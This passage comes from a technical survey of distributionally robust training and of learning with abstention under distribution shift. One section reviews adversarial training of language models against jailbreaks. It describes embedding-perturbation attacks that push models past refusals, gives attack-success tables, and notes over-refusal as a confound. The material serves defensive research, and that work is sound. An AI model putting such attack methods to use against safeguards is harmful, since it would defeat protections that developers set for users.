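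The adversary can choose the perturbations without knowing the weights, because the weights are never negative and so raising the loss on any example never lowers the weighted loss. The KL formula from the section on reweighting then applies to the perturbed losses $\tilde\ell_i$, and the learner minimizes $\lambda\log\big(\frac1n\sum_i\exp(\tilde\ell_i/\lambda)\big)$. A very large $\lambda$ gives ordinary adversarial training, and a perturbation budget of zero gives ordinary KL reweighting.

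The combined adversary is stronger than either alone. In the earlier example of four correctly classified points, reweighting alone causes no errors, and moving each point by up to 0.3 raises the error rate to 25%. If the adversary can also double the weight of any point, it doubles the weight of the misclassified one, which raises the error rate to 50%.

Sow, Lin and colleagues (2023) trained CIFAR-10 networks this way in *Doubly Robust Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training*. Accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack rose from 49.3% with standard adversarial training to 57.7%. On the weakest 30% of classes, it rose from 28.4% to 40.1%. But under AutoAttack, a stronger combination of several attacks, accuracy rose only from 45.2% to 45.6%, and two other versions of the method lost about a point. Most of the apparent gain probably came from images that could still be attacked successfully, but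 on which PGD failed. The method gained more on images of house numbers, where accuracy under AutoAttack rose by 2 to 3 points.

The earlier result about error rates suggests that reweighting individual examples will help little here. If we count an image as an error whenever some allowed perturbation makes the model misclassify it, the model with the lowest average error under attack is also the best against the combined adversary, so reweighting adds nothing unless we restrict it.

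One restriction is to let the adversary reweight only whole classes. In *Revisiting adversarial training for the worst-performing class*, Pethick, Chrysos and Cevher (2023) draw half of the training examples evenly from all classes and half from a distribution that shifts toward classes with high perturbed losses. On CIFAR-10, worst-class accuracy under PGD rose from 23.5% to 32.0%, while average accuracy fell from 51.4% to 50.1%. When they reweighted individual examples instead, worst-class accuracy reached only 23.7%.

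Class reweighting also raised worst-class accuracy under AutoAttack, from 12.6% to 20.7%. The exact gain is uncertain because worst-class accuracy had a standard deviation of about 5 points over three runs. On CIFAR-100, worst-class accuracy rose only from 0% to 4%, and average accuracy fell by 3 points. Combining reweighting with adversarial training can therefore work, but as with group DRO, most of the benefit seems to come from choosing sensible groups.

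### Embedding attacks on language models

Developers train language models to refuse certain requests, and attackers look for prompts that get around the refusals. Searching for such prompts during training is slow because text can't be changed in small gradient steps. But a language model converts each token (a word or part of a word) into a list of numbers called an embedding, which an adversary can adjust by gradient ascent, just as it adjusts pixels. Continuous adversarial training (CAT) perturbs the embeddings of harmful requests to make a harmful answer more likely, then trains the model to refuse anyway. As with the perturbed image representations in an earlier section, a perturbed embedding may not correspond to any real text.

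WARDEN, the method in *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models*, keeps this attack and changes only how training combines the losses. Within each batch, it replaces the average of the perturbed losses with the KL formula above. The paper adds WARDEN to CAT and two related methods, CAPO and MixAT. CAPO trains on preferences between a good and a bad answer, without separate data to keep the model helpful. MixAT adds attacks on the text itself to the embedding attacks.

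The table shows the version that recomputes $\lambda$ for every batch. Attack success is the average over four types of attack, and lower is better.

| Model | Base method | Attack success, base | Attack success, with WARDEN | Harmless requests answered, base | Harmless requests answered, with WARDEN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | CAPO | 44.1% | 20.6% | 97.5% | 95% |
| Mistral-7B | CAT | 10.0% | 5.8% | 100% | 95% |
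| Zephyr-7B | CAPO | 22.6% | 12.1% | 97.5% | 47.5% |
| Zephyr-7B | CAT | 7.5% | 6.3% | 90% | 97.5% |
| Llama 2 7B | CAPO | 0% | 0.1% | 85% | 97.5% |
| Llama 2 7B | CAT | 10.6% | 6.5% | 97.5% | 97.5% |
| Llama 3 8B | CAT | 6.3% | 4.5% | 100% | 100% |

The largest gain, with CAPO on Mistral, is convincing. The tests use 40 harmful behaviors, so each behavior accounts for 2.5 percentage points on most of the attacks. Plain harmful requests succeeded for 27 of the 40 behaviors before reweighting and 13 after, a far larger drop than chance would explain. The model still answered 95% of harmless requests, so the drop didn't come from refusing everything.

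The smaller gains are much less certain. With CAT on Mistral, nearly all the improvement came from one type of attack, which succeeded on 13 behaviors before and 7 after. If we treat the two results as independent samples, chance could easily produce a difference that large. With MixAT on Zephyr, average attack success fell from 1.25% to zero, a difference of about one behavior on each of two attacks.

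Over-refusal weakens two of the other results. In the version that learns $\lambda$ gradually, CAT with WARDEN cut attack success on Llama 3 to zero, but the model then answered only 65% of harmless requests. The paper notes this but not the similar problem with CAPO on Zephyr, where the share of harmless requests answered fell from 97.5% to 47.5%, or to 55% with the learned $\lambda$. A model that refuses about half of harmless requests will also refuse more attacks, so the drop in attack success from 22.6% to 12.1% is weak evidence that reweighting helped.

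The strength of the reweighting matters a great deal. On Mistral with CAPO, the best KL radius was about 0.1, and larger values made the model easier to attack. A radius of 0.1 is a fairly weak adversary; in the hypothetical hospital, it would let the share of children rise from 10% to about 26%. With $\lambda$ fixed at 5, attacks succeeded 53.6% of the time, worse than the 44.1% without reweighting. The paper concludes that $\lambda$ has to adapt to each batch. But a $\lambda$ of 5 gives nearly equal weights unless the losses differ by several units, so the gap may also mean that results vary a lot between training runs.

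WARDEN reweights the attacks a model has seen in training, and the paper acknowledges that this does not guarantee robustness to very different attacks.

### Covering more of the natural prompts

A model can resist an elaborate attack and still comply when someone rewords or translates the same request. Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, attribute this to two sources of error. Training can fail to find the worst perturbation of a given prompt (poor local search), and the training prompts can leave out many natural ways of asking (poor coverage). Better local search can't fix poor coverage, because a reworded request may lie far from every training prompt.

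Their method, Distributional Adversarial Training (DAT), uses a generator to widen the coverage. Most language models produce a response from a prompt. DAT uses a diffusion language model, which learned the joint distribution of prompts and responses and can therefore also propose prompts that fit a given response. Let $g(x\mid y)$ be its distribution of prompts $x$ for a harmful response $y$, and let $y_{\text{ref}}$ be a refusal. Training minimizes

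$$\mathbb{E}_{y}\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim g(x\mid y)}\Big[\max_{\delta}\big\{\log p_\theta(y\mid x+\delta)-\log p_\theta(y_{\text{ref}}\mid x+\delta)\big\}\Big]+\mu K(\theta).$$

The term in braces is high when the model assigns a higher probability to the harmful response than to the refusal. The adversary raises it by adding a perturbation $\delta$ to the prompt's embeddings, and training lowers it. $K(\theta)$ measures how far the model's answers to ordinary prompts have drifted from those of the original model, and $\mu$ sets how strongly that drift is penalized.

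The outer expectation averages over prompts and does not search for their worst distribution, so DAT is adversarial training on a broader dataset, not DRO over a broader ambiguity set. In the generative ambiguity sets described earlier, the adversary adjusts the generator to raise the loss, whereas DAT keeps its generator fixed. DAT comes closest to a worst case over prompts when it filters them once before training, keeping the 16 most effective of 1,000 generated prompts for each behavior. This resembles CVaR over the worst 1.6% of prompts, but the selection does not change as the model learns.

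Hu and colleagues also bound the error from using a generator in place of real prompts. Suppose the perturbed loss always lies between $-M$ and $M$. Let $\varepsilon$ be the average total variation distance between the real prompts for a harmful response and the generated ones, where total variation is the largest difference in the probability that two distributions give to any event. Then

$$|R_{\text{real}}-R_{\text{generated}}|\le 2M\varepsilon,$$

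where $R$ is the average perturbed loss over each set of prompts. The bound is correct but says little about the trained models. Two averages between $-M$ and $M$ can never differ by more than $2M$, so the bound is informative only if $\varepsilon$ is well below 1, and the paper never measures $\varepsilon$. The filter makes this worse. Even with a perfect generator, keeping only the top 1.6% of its prompts would produce a distribution at a distance of about 0.98 from the real one.

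The experiments are more informative. They trained on behaviors from one benchmark and tested on 100 from another, so each behavior is worth one point. These are the success rates on Llama 3 8B:

| Attack | No adversarial training | Perturbation alone (CAT) | Generated prompts alone | Both (DAT) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient-guided search | 39% | 4% | 20% | 8% |
| Rewriting by another model | 30% | 13% | 13% | 8% |
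| Random alterations | 99% | 0% | 88% | 0% |
| Repeated plain requests | 33% | 0% | 4% | 2% |
| Prompts from a diffusion model | 98% | 88% | 23% | 32% |
| Any of the five | 100% | 88% | 88% | 36% |

DAT's 36% in the last row is far better than the 88% for either part alone. The 88% figures have different causes, since perturbation alone left the model open to generated prompts, while generated prompts alone left it open to random alterations. This supports the claim that coverage and local search are separate problems.

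It is weaker evidence that DAT protects against new attacks. DAT's only large improvement over perturbation alone is on prompts from a diffusion model, the same kind of generator that supplied the training prompts. The other four attacks succeeded on average 4.3% of the time against perturbation alone and 4.5% against DAT. DAT did better against rewriting and worse against gradient-guided search, but neither difference is large enough to mean much with 100 behaviors.

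DAT does better on a larger model, Qwen2.5-14B. Compared with perturbation alone, it reduced the rate at which any attack succeeded from 93% to 18%, and the average success rate over the four attacks without a diffusion model from 8.5% to 2%. The success rate of rewriting by another model, probably the closest of the four to natural rewording, fell from 14% to zero. However, DAT used 40 search steps per prompt on this model, while the comparison method used 20. DAT also lowered the model's score on a test of whether it answers harmless requests that look risky, from 54% to 46%. Some of the gain may therefore come from a longer search or more refusals. On Llama 3, both methods scored 46% on this test, so the comparison there is cleaner.

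The gain on generated prompts matters more if those prompts resemble what people actually write. Hu and colleagues argue that they do, because prompts that defeat one model tend to defeat others, which suggests that they exploit patterns in language rather than quirks of one network. That is reasonable evidence that the weakness is real. The most direct test would have been translated requests, one of the failures that motivated the work, but the five attacks did not include them.

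Two further experiments show that both the number and the choice of prompts matter. Increasing the number of generated prompts per behavior from 1 to 16 cut the success rate of the diffusion attack from 54% to 22%. But when training used the 16 least effective prompts, with settings that gave similar rates of compliance with harmless requests, the attack succeeded 61% of the time, so training on a single effective prompt worked better than training on 16 ineffective ones. Both experiments tested only the diffusion attack, so they don't show whether more prompts also help against other attacks.

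### Robust preference training

Developers also train language models on comparisons, in which a person has marked one of two responses to a prompt as better. Direct preference optimization (DPO) does this without a separate reward model. It gives each comparison a margin,

$$m=\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-\mid x)}\right],$$

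where $y^+$ is the preferred response, $y^-$ the rejected one, $\pi_\theta$ the model in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ a fixed reference model and $\beta$ a scale. The loss is $\log(1+e^{-m})$, so training raises the probability of preferred responses relative to rejected ones.

*TPO* (Jian and Yang, 2026) separates three shifts that can make preference comparisons unrepresentative. The mix of user groups may change, the prompts within a group may change, and people may disagree with the recorded preferences. Most earlier robust versions of DPO handle one of these shifts or put a single uncertainty ball around the whole distribution. TPO uses three adversaries, each with its own radius: one reweights groups, one perturbs prompt embeddings, and one flips preferences. The first two are the kinds of adversary this section combines, and TPO adds the third for labels.

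The effect of the label adversary is easy to work out. Flipping a preference changes the loss from $\log(1+e^{-m})$ to $\log(1+e^{m})$, an increase of exactly $m$. If the adversary may flip a preference with probability at most $\rho$, the worst-case loss is

$$\log(1+e^{-m})+\rho\max(m,0).$$

In ordinary DPO, increasing the margin on a comparison always lowers its loss. With the penalty, the best margin for $\rho<0.5$ is $\log\frac{1-\rho}{\rho}$. If a developer thinks one preference in ten may be wrong, then $\rho=0.1$ and the best margin is 2.2, which corresponds to 90% confidence in the recorded preference. This adversary therefore limits the model's confidence in each label, whereas reweighting by loss tends to make the model fit mislabeled examples more closely.

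Researchers disagree about whether the other two adversaries are needed. *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) protects only against uncertain preferences, arguing that uncertainty about prompts and responses shrinks as developers collect more data, while human preferences stay noisy however many comparisons they collect. This is a good argument if the problem is a small sample, but not if the users or their questions change.

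Jian and Yang report results better than or competitive with those of standard and robust DPO under several shifts. Their theory covers only simple log-linear models, and the parameter error shrinks slowly, at a rate of about $n^{-1/4}$, where $n$ is the size of the smallest group. *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) raises a more basic limit, that preference labels can be systematically wrong. If most raters favor confident answers over correct ones, for example, a small allowance for flipped labels will not make the model prefer the correct answers.

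### Reweighting math problems

Reweighting can also improve a language model without making it more robust to shift. *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (Panaganti, Liang and colleagues, 2026) adapts group DRO to training on math problems. It builds on GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning in which the model tries each problem several times and learns from the attempts that did better than its average on that problem.

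Prompt-GDRO sorts problems into groups by how often the model has recently solved them. It keeps a running average of each group's loss and makes larger updates on problems from groups with higher averages. A problem moves to another group as the model gets better at it, so the groups change during training, unlike those in Waterbirds or the hospital example.

For three sizes of Qwen3 model, the share of test problems solved at least once in eight attempts (pass@8) rose from 50.7% to 55.7%, from 56.3% to 63.7% and from 62.0% to 67.6%. The average gain is about 6 percentage points, or 10.6% in relative terms. These scores come from the best checkpoint of each run, so they may be somewhat higher than a developer would get by deciding in advance when to stop training.

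These figures show better training, but several details suggest that protection against a worst-case distribution is not the reason. Early in training, the weights favored problems the model could already solve fairly often over those it always failed. This suits GRPO, which compares attempts at the same problem and learns almost nothing when all of them fail. A true worst-case adversary would concentrate on the unsolved problems and might leave the model with very little to learn from.

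Panaganti and colleagues also tried a method that leaves the weights unchanged and gives some groups more attempts per problem, while keeping the average the same. Its relative gain was 10.1%, almost as large as the gain from reweighting. Both methods probably help by using more computation where the model can still learn.

GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, is the closest thing to a test of shift, since the training problems were all mathematical. Prompt-GDRO raised average accuracy on it by 1.6 to 5.3 points. But it also raised accuracy on mathematics, and without a trend line like the one Taori and colleagues fitted for image classifiers, we can't tell whether the science gains exceed what we would expect from the math gains. In a small experiment on another math dataset, which is more relevant to robustness, accuracy on the worst group rose from 33.9% to 39.6%, although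 this concerns known groups and not a new kind of problem.

### Choosing the mixture of training data

Developers train language models on text from several domains, such as websites, books and code, and must decide how much of each to include. DoReMi (Xie et al., 2023) uses group DRO to choose the proportions. According to *Data Mixing Agent* (2025), DoReMi first trains a reference model on an initial mixture, then trains a proxy model with group DRO to find better proportions for training the final model.

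The adversary does not use the raw loss of each domain. It uses the excess loss, which is the proxy's loss minus the reference model's:

$$\min_\theta\;\max_w\;\sum_k w_k\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_k}\big[\ell_\theta(x)-\ell_{\text{ref}}(x)\big].$$

Here $D_k$ is a domain and $w_k$ its share. Subtracting the reference model's loss matters because some text is hard for any model to predict. If the proxy has a loss of 4 on one domain and 2 on another, an adversary using raw losses would put more weight on the first. If the reference model's losses are 3.9 and 1.5, the excess losses are 0.1 and 0.5, and an adversary using these puts more weight on the second, where there is more room to improve. Using excess loss partly addresses the problem that the best achievable score differs between groups, but it depends on having a good reference model.

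DoReMi averages the adversary's weights over the proxy's training, then trains the final model on that fixed mixture. This last stage is ordinary training, with no adversary to adjust the mixture to the final model's weaknesses. *Harnessing the Potential of Optimizing Data Mixtures via Bayesian Domain Reweighting* (2026) reports that the weights can vary widely during the proxy's training, so reaching a stable mixture may require going through a large part of the data.

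Liang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *DataFlex*, retested DoReMi with a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on 6 billion and 30 billion tokens. DoReMi beat the default proportions both at predicting text and on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. So did ODM, which adjusts the proportions during training but does not solve a worst-case problem. The comparison supports choosing the mixture carefully, but it did not test whether DoReMi's models lose less accuracy than others on text from a domain missing from training.

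## Guarantees against any test distribution when the model may decline to answer

Every guarantee so far holds only for a stated set of test distributions. Some work in learning theory lets the adversary choose any test inputs, but also lets the model decline to answer some of them.

### Why a model that always answers can fail

Suppose patients are ill exactly when a lab reading is at or above some unknown threshold. Of ten training patients, five are healthy with readings of 3 or less, and five are ill with readings of 7 or more. Thresholds of 4 and 6 both fit all ten patients. If every test patient has a reading of 5, they are all ill if the threshold is 4 and all healthy if it is 6. Whichever answer the model gives for these patients, it is wrong about all of them under one of the two thresholds, and guessing at random would be wrong about half the time.

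More training data narrows the gap but does not close it. With 1,000 readings spread evenly between 0 and 10, the gap around the threshold is about 0.02 wide on average. Only 0.2% of ordinary patients fall inside it, but an adversary can still choose every test patient from that gap.

For thresholds, it is enough to decline inside the gap, but other rules are harder. Suppose patients are ill when their reading lies inside some unknown interval, and all the training patients are healthy. The interval could lie between any two neighboring training readings, so a model that must rule out errors before seeing the test readings has to decline almost everywhere. If the model sees the test readings, even without labels, it can decline in any gap that contains more than $k$ of them and answer "healthy" elsewhere. The true interval lies within a single gap, so the model makes at most $k$ errors. Goldwasser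 and colleagues argue that a general guarantee needs both the option to decline and unlabeled test inputs.

### What the guarantee bounds

Their learner receives $n$ labeled examples with inputs from a distribution $P$, and $n$ unlabeled test inputs from any distribution $Q$. It outputs a classifier $h$ and a set $S$ of inputs on which to answer. If $f$ is the true rule, the guarantee bounds two quantities:

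$$\mathrm{err}_Q=\Pr_{x\sim Q}\big[x\in S,\;h(x)\ne f(x)\big],\qquad \mathrm{ref}_P=\Pr_{x\sim P}\big[x\notin S\big].$$

The guarantees bound the rate of wrong answers on cases from the test distribution $Q$ and the refusal rate $\mathrm{ref}_P$ on ordinary cases from the training distribution $P$. No method can bound the refusal rate on $Q$ in general, because the model may be right to refuse every case in a test set that has nothing in common with the training data. But the refusal rate on $Q$ is at most $\mathrm{ref}_P$ plus the total variation distance between $P$ and $Q$.

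A second bound is better when the test distribution contains familiar cases in new proportions. If no case is more than $\Lambda$ times as common under $Q$ as under $P$, the refusal rate on $Q$ is at most $\Lambda\,\mathrm{ref}_P$. In the hypothetical hospital, raising the share of children from 10% to 50% makes each kind of child five times as common. A model that declines on 1% of the original patients would therefore decline on at most 5% of the new ones.

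With probability at least $1-\delta$, the algorithm achieves

$$\mathrm{ref}_P\le\epsilon^*,\qquad \mathrm{err}_Q\le2\epsilon^*,\qquad \epsilon^*=\sqrt{\frac{8d\ln(2n)}{n}}+\frac{8\ln(16/\delta)}{n},$$

where $d$ is the VC dimension of the class of possible rules (1 for thresholds). For thresholds and $\delta=5\%$, 10,000 examples guarantee at most 9.4% refusals and 18.7% errors, and a million guarantee 1.1% and 2.2%. The rate of $\sqrt{d/n}$ is the best possible in general, apart from logarithmic factors. Halving the bound takes about four times as much data, compared with twice as much in ordinary learning without a shift or label noise.

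The main assumption is that the same rule $f$, from a known class, labels both the training and test data. In another version of the theorem, the error bound holds even when the adversary sees the training data and $h$ before choosing the test inputs.

### Rejectron, step by step

The algorithm, Rejectron, works as follows:

1. Fit a classifier $h$ to the labeled training data.
2. Among the rules that agree with $h$ on every training input, find the one that disagrees with $h$ on the most test inputs not yet refused.
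3. If it disagrees on more than a fraction $\epsilon$ of the test set, decline wherever the two rules differ, and return to step 2.
4. Otherwise stop, and answer with $h$ on everything that remains.

In the threshold example, suppose $h$ has a threshold of 5 and $\epsilon=10\%$. The ten test patients have readings of 1, 2, 4, 4, 4, 6, 6, 8, 9 and 9.

| Round | Alternative threshold | Test readings in dispute | Action |
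|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.5 | 4, 4, 4 (30%) | Decline from 3.5 up to 5 |
| 2 | 6.5 | 6, 6 (20%) | Decline from 5 up to 6.5 |
| 3 | None | None (0%) | Stop |

The final model labels readings below 3.5 "healthy" and readings at 6.5 or above "ill". A threshold of 0 would have disputed five test readings in the first round, but the algorithm can't use it because it contradicts the labels of the five healthy training patients.

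The error bound follows because the true rule is always one of the candidates in step 2. If $h$ still answered and got wrong more than 10% of the test set, the true rule would disagree with it on those cases, and the algorithm could not have stopped. If there had been only one reading of 6, the algorithm would have stopped after the first round and answered that patient, possibly wrongly.

The algorithm rarely declines on ordinary cases because it never declines on a training input. Each round removes more than a fraction $\epsilon$ of the test inputs, so there are at most $1/\epsilon$ rounds. The region where it declines therefore has a fairly simple description, and a simple region that contains none of the $n$ training inputs is unlikely to contain many new inputs from the same source.

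Step 2 can be solved as an ordinary training problem. The algorithm builds a dataset with $n+1$ copies of each training input, labeled by $h$, and one copy of each remaining test input, given the opposite of $h$'s label. It then finds the rule that makes the fewest mistakes on this dataset. This search can be computationally infeasible even for simple classes of rules. *Efficient Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (Kalai and Kanade, 2021) replaces it with an easier problem called reliable learning, which tolerates label noise in only one direction. The paper also proves that learning with abstention under arbitrary test distributions is as hard as reliable learning, so no easier problem could take the place of reliable learning here.

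Goldwasser and colleagues tested a simplified version of their method on handwritten letters. They took one misclassified image of each of eight letters, made 3,000 nearly identical copies of each image, and mixed the copies with ordinary images. SelectiveNet, a network that learns when to decline from training data alone, had an error rate of 76.8%. The simplified method trains a second classifier to tell training images from test images, and declines to label images that clearly belong to the test set. With a suitable cutoff, it made few errors and rarely declined on ordinary letters. But thousands of near-copies are easy to detect, and a more varied attack would have been a harder test.

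### Rejecting the whole test set

Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2023), in *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift*, seek guarantees that efficient algorithms can achieve. Their learner either accepts the test set and answers every case, or rejects the whole set. If it accepts, its error on the test distribution must be at most $\epsilon$. If the input distribution has not changed, it must accept. Both conditions must hold with high probability, and the second rules out a learner that rejects everything.

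This approach is less selective than Rejectron. Five of the ten test patients have readings in the gap between 3 and 7, so no classifier can guarantee a 10% error rate on all ten. The learner would have to reject all ten, including the other five, whom Rejectron can diagnose.

One method compares moments, which are averages of products of features, such as the mean of $x$ or $x^2$. The learner declines to answer if any moment of the test inputs, up to a chosen degree, differs noticeably from its value under the training distribution. Otherwise, it fits a polynomial to the training labels and predicts each test label from the polynomial's sign.

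The method works for rules that lie between two polynomials, $p_{\text{down}}(x)\le f(x)\le p_{\text{up}}(x)$, at every input. The average squared gap between the two must also be small on the training distribution. If the gap is $a+bx$, for example, its average square is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(a+bx)^2\big]=a^2+2ab\,\mathbb{E}[x]+b^2\,\mathbb{E}[x^2].$$

The average gap between the two polynomials depends only on the distribution's moments, so if the test moments match the training moments, the gap is just as small on the test distribution. The polynomials enclose the rule at every point, so they still enclose it whichever test distribution the adversary chooses.

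The running time depends heavily on the class of rules. Here $m$ is the number of features, and the times leave out logarithmic factors in the exponent for the noisy case:

| Rule | Training inputs | Label noise | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat boundary through the origin | Gaussian and similar | Yes | Polynomial in $m$ and $1/\epsilon$ |
| Any flat boundary | Gaussian | No | $m^{O(\log(1/\epsilon))}$ |
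| Any flat boundary | Gaussian or random bits | Yes | $m^{O(1/\epsilon^2)}$ |
| Decision tree of size $s$ | Random bits | Yes | $m^{O(\log(s/\epsilon))}$ |
| Any convex region | Gaussian | No | At least $2^{\Omega(m)}$ |

For a target error of 10%, the exponent for an arbitrary flat boundary is about 2 without label noise and about 100 with it, ignoring constants.

The test inputs may follow any distribution, but the training inputs must follow a simple one, and real data such as X-rays and emails do not. *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Klivans, Patel and colleagues, 2026) shows that some such assumption is necessary. It converts any efficient learner that rejects whole test sets, and works for every training distribution, into an efficient one that declines case by case. When the original learner rejects a test set, it has detected a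 difference between the training and test inputs. The method amplifies this difference until it can divide the inputs into regions, then declines in those that contain almost only test inputs. Researchers believe that the case-by-case problem is intractable for flat boundaries, and if so, the whole-set problem is too. The difficulty disappears if the learner can request labels for inputs it chooses, before it sees the test set.

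### Small shifts and noisy labels

Comparing moments can be far too strict. If 1,000 patients' readings average 5 and a typing error turns one into a million, the mean rises to about 1,005 and the learner rejects all 1,000 patients. Goel, Shetty and colleagues (2024), in *Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift*, remove such outliers first. They search for a polynomial whose average square is much larger on the test inputs than on the training distribution, and discard the region where the square is largest. Their learner accepts test sets whose total variation distance from the training inputs is up to order $\epsilon$. The same procedure gave the first efficient case-by-case learners for flat boundaries and decision trees, again with simple training distributions.

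Chandrasekaran, Gkrinias and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift*, extend this to more kinds of rules by requiring only the average gap between the two polynomials to be small, not the average squared gap. They also allow for label noise. Let $\eta$ be the permitted refusal rate on ordinary cases, and take the rule with the lowest sum of training and test error. If its two errors are $\lambda_{\text{train}}$ and $\lambda_{\text{test}}$, and $\mathrm{opt}$ is the lowest training error of any rule in the class, the bound on wrong answers is

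$$\lambda_{\text{test}}+\frac{1}{\eta}\big(\lambda_{\text{train}}+\mathrm{opt}\big)+\epsilon.$$

If all three error rates are 1%, this is 21% plus $\epsilon$ at a refusal rate of 10%, and 11% plus $\epsilon$ at a refusal rate of 20%. Even a little noise therefore weakens the guarantee considerably, and some of this weakening is unavoidable. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that when the best rule errs on 1% of cases in both distributions, no method can guarantee that errors and refusals are both below about 3.5%.

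For learners that reject whole test sets, the standard error bound is $\lambda+\mathrm{opt}+\epsilon$, where $\lambda=\lambda_{\text{train}}+\lambda_{\text{test}}$. *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Stavropoulos, 2026) removes the $\mathrm{opt}$ term by requiring that, for every rule $f$ in the class, the learned rule $h$ disagrees with $f$ on the test inputs at most as often as $f$ errs in training, plus $\epsilon$. The test error of $h$ is at most its disagreement with $f$ plus the test error of $f$, so choosing the $f$ with the lowest combined training and test error gives $\lambda+\epsilon$. If the best rule errs on 5% of cases and nothing shifts, the bound falls from 15% to 10%, plus $\epsilon$. The paper also proves that, even with Gaussian training inputs, a broad family of algorithms needs at least $m^{\Omega(1/\epsilon)}$ time to meet this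 condition for flat boundaries.

### What the guarantees cost

Rejectron declines to answer wherever the training data don't determine the label, whether or not $h$ is right. If the true threshold in the example is 5, $h$ would have correctly diagnosed all five patients on whom Rejectron declined. A hospital with a new scanner might likewise be unable to use a model that still works, because Rejectron declines on the new images.

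Refusals can also fall mostly on one group. Goldwasser and colleagues discuss commercial systems that classify gender from photographs and are much less accurate for people with dark skin. A version that declined on those faces would make fewer errors, but it would deny the service to the people the training data left out. Goldwasser and colleagues advise collecting more diverse data or not using machine learning for the task.

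These methods also do not protect against a change in the labeling rule. In the earlier flu example, a new virus reverses the 70% and 30% shares of flu and colds among patients with the same symptoms. The inputs look the same as before, so no learner can detect the change from unlabeled data, and a learner that rejects whole test sets must accept this one. Every rule's training and test errors on these patients add up to 100%, so $\lambda=1$ and the error bound is useless.

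A method that needs the test inputs in advance suits a clinic that processes scans in daily batches better than a system that must answer at once. *Tight Mistake—Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections* (Blanchard, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) studies cases that arrive one at a time, some ordinary and some inserted by an adversary. Refusals on inserted cases don't count against the learner, but it can't tell which cases those are. If it knows the ordinary distribution, then on 10,000 cases labeled by a threshold rule it makes at most 32 mistakes and refuses an average of at most two ordinary cases. If it doesn't know the distribution, and the adversary chooses the inserted cases beforehand, both numbers are on the order of 100. The learner doesn't need the test inputs in advance, but it must find out the correct labels afterward, at least for the cases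 it answers.

A related problem is deciding when a machine should stop acting. *Learning When to Stop* (Goel, Pei and Wang, 2026) extends Rejectron to this problem, and gives the example of a car that learned to drive on dry roads and then meets a blizzard. The method compares the car's driving policy with $K$ others that also fit the training demonstrations, and stops the car as soon as one of them would act differently. The paper proves that some random way of choosing the $K$ policies misses the expert's first disagreement with the car's policy in at most $1/(K+1)$ of the recorded test drives on average, or 1% with 99 policies, however long the drives are. The method needs recordings of an expert driving in the new conditions, but not the expert's steering commands.

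### The distance from deep networks

Rejectron does not work with a network large enough to fit any labels. For any classifier $h$, another setting of the network's parameters could agree with $h$ on every training image and disagree with it on every new one, so the algorithm would decline to classify every new image. The formula for $\epsilon^*$ also gives no useful guarantee for such a network, because it exceeds 1 once the VC dimension is as large as the number of examples.

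Efficient guarantees exist for some small networks. *Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift* (Chandrasekaran, Klivans and colleagues, 2025) gives a polynomial-time method for networks with one hidden layer of smooth units, provided the training inputs are bounded and well behaved. For $t$ layers and a target error of $\epsilon$, the running time includes a factor of $2^{O((\log(1/\epsilon))^{t-1})}$. Ignoring constants, this factor is about 100 for two layers and about $10^{88}$ for four when $\epsilon = 0.01$.

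Researchers have adapted the search for disagreement to larger networks, with weaker guarantees. In *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, Rosenfeld and Garg (2023) train a second classifier to disagree with the first on unlabeled test data, and use the amount of disagreement to bound the first classifier's error. The bound depends on an extra condition, which held in practically all their tests.

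It also depends on how well the search works, since a search that finds too little disagreement makes the model look safer than it is. *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* (Marchant, Cullen and colleagues, 2025) proves that even perfectly minimizing the losses used in earlier searches can fail to find the greatest disagreement. The paper proposes a loss without this flaw, which gave more accurate estimates in its experiments. But gradient descent on a deep network may still miss the classifier that disagrees most, much as PGD can miss the worst perturbation of an image.
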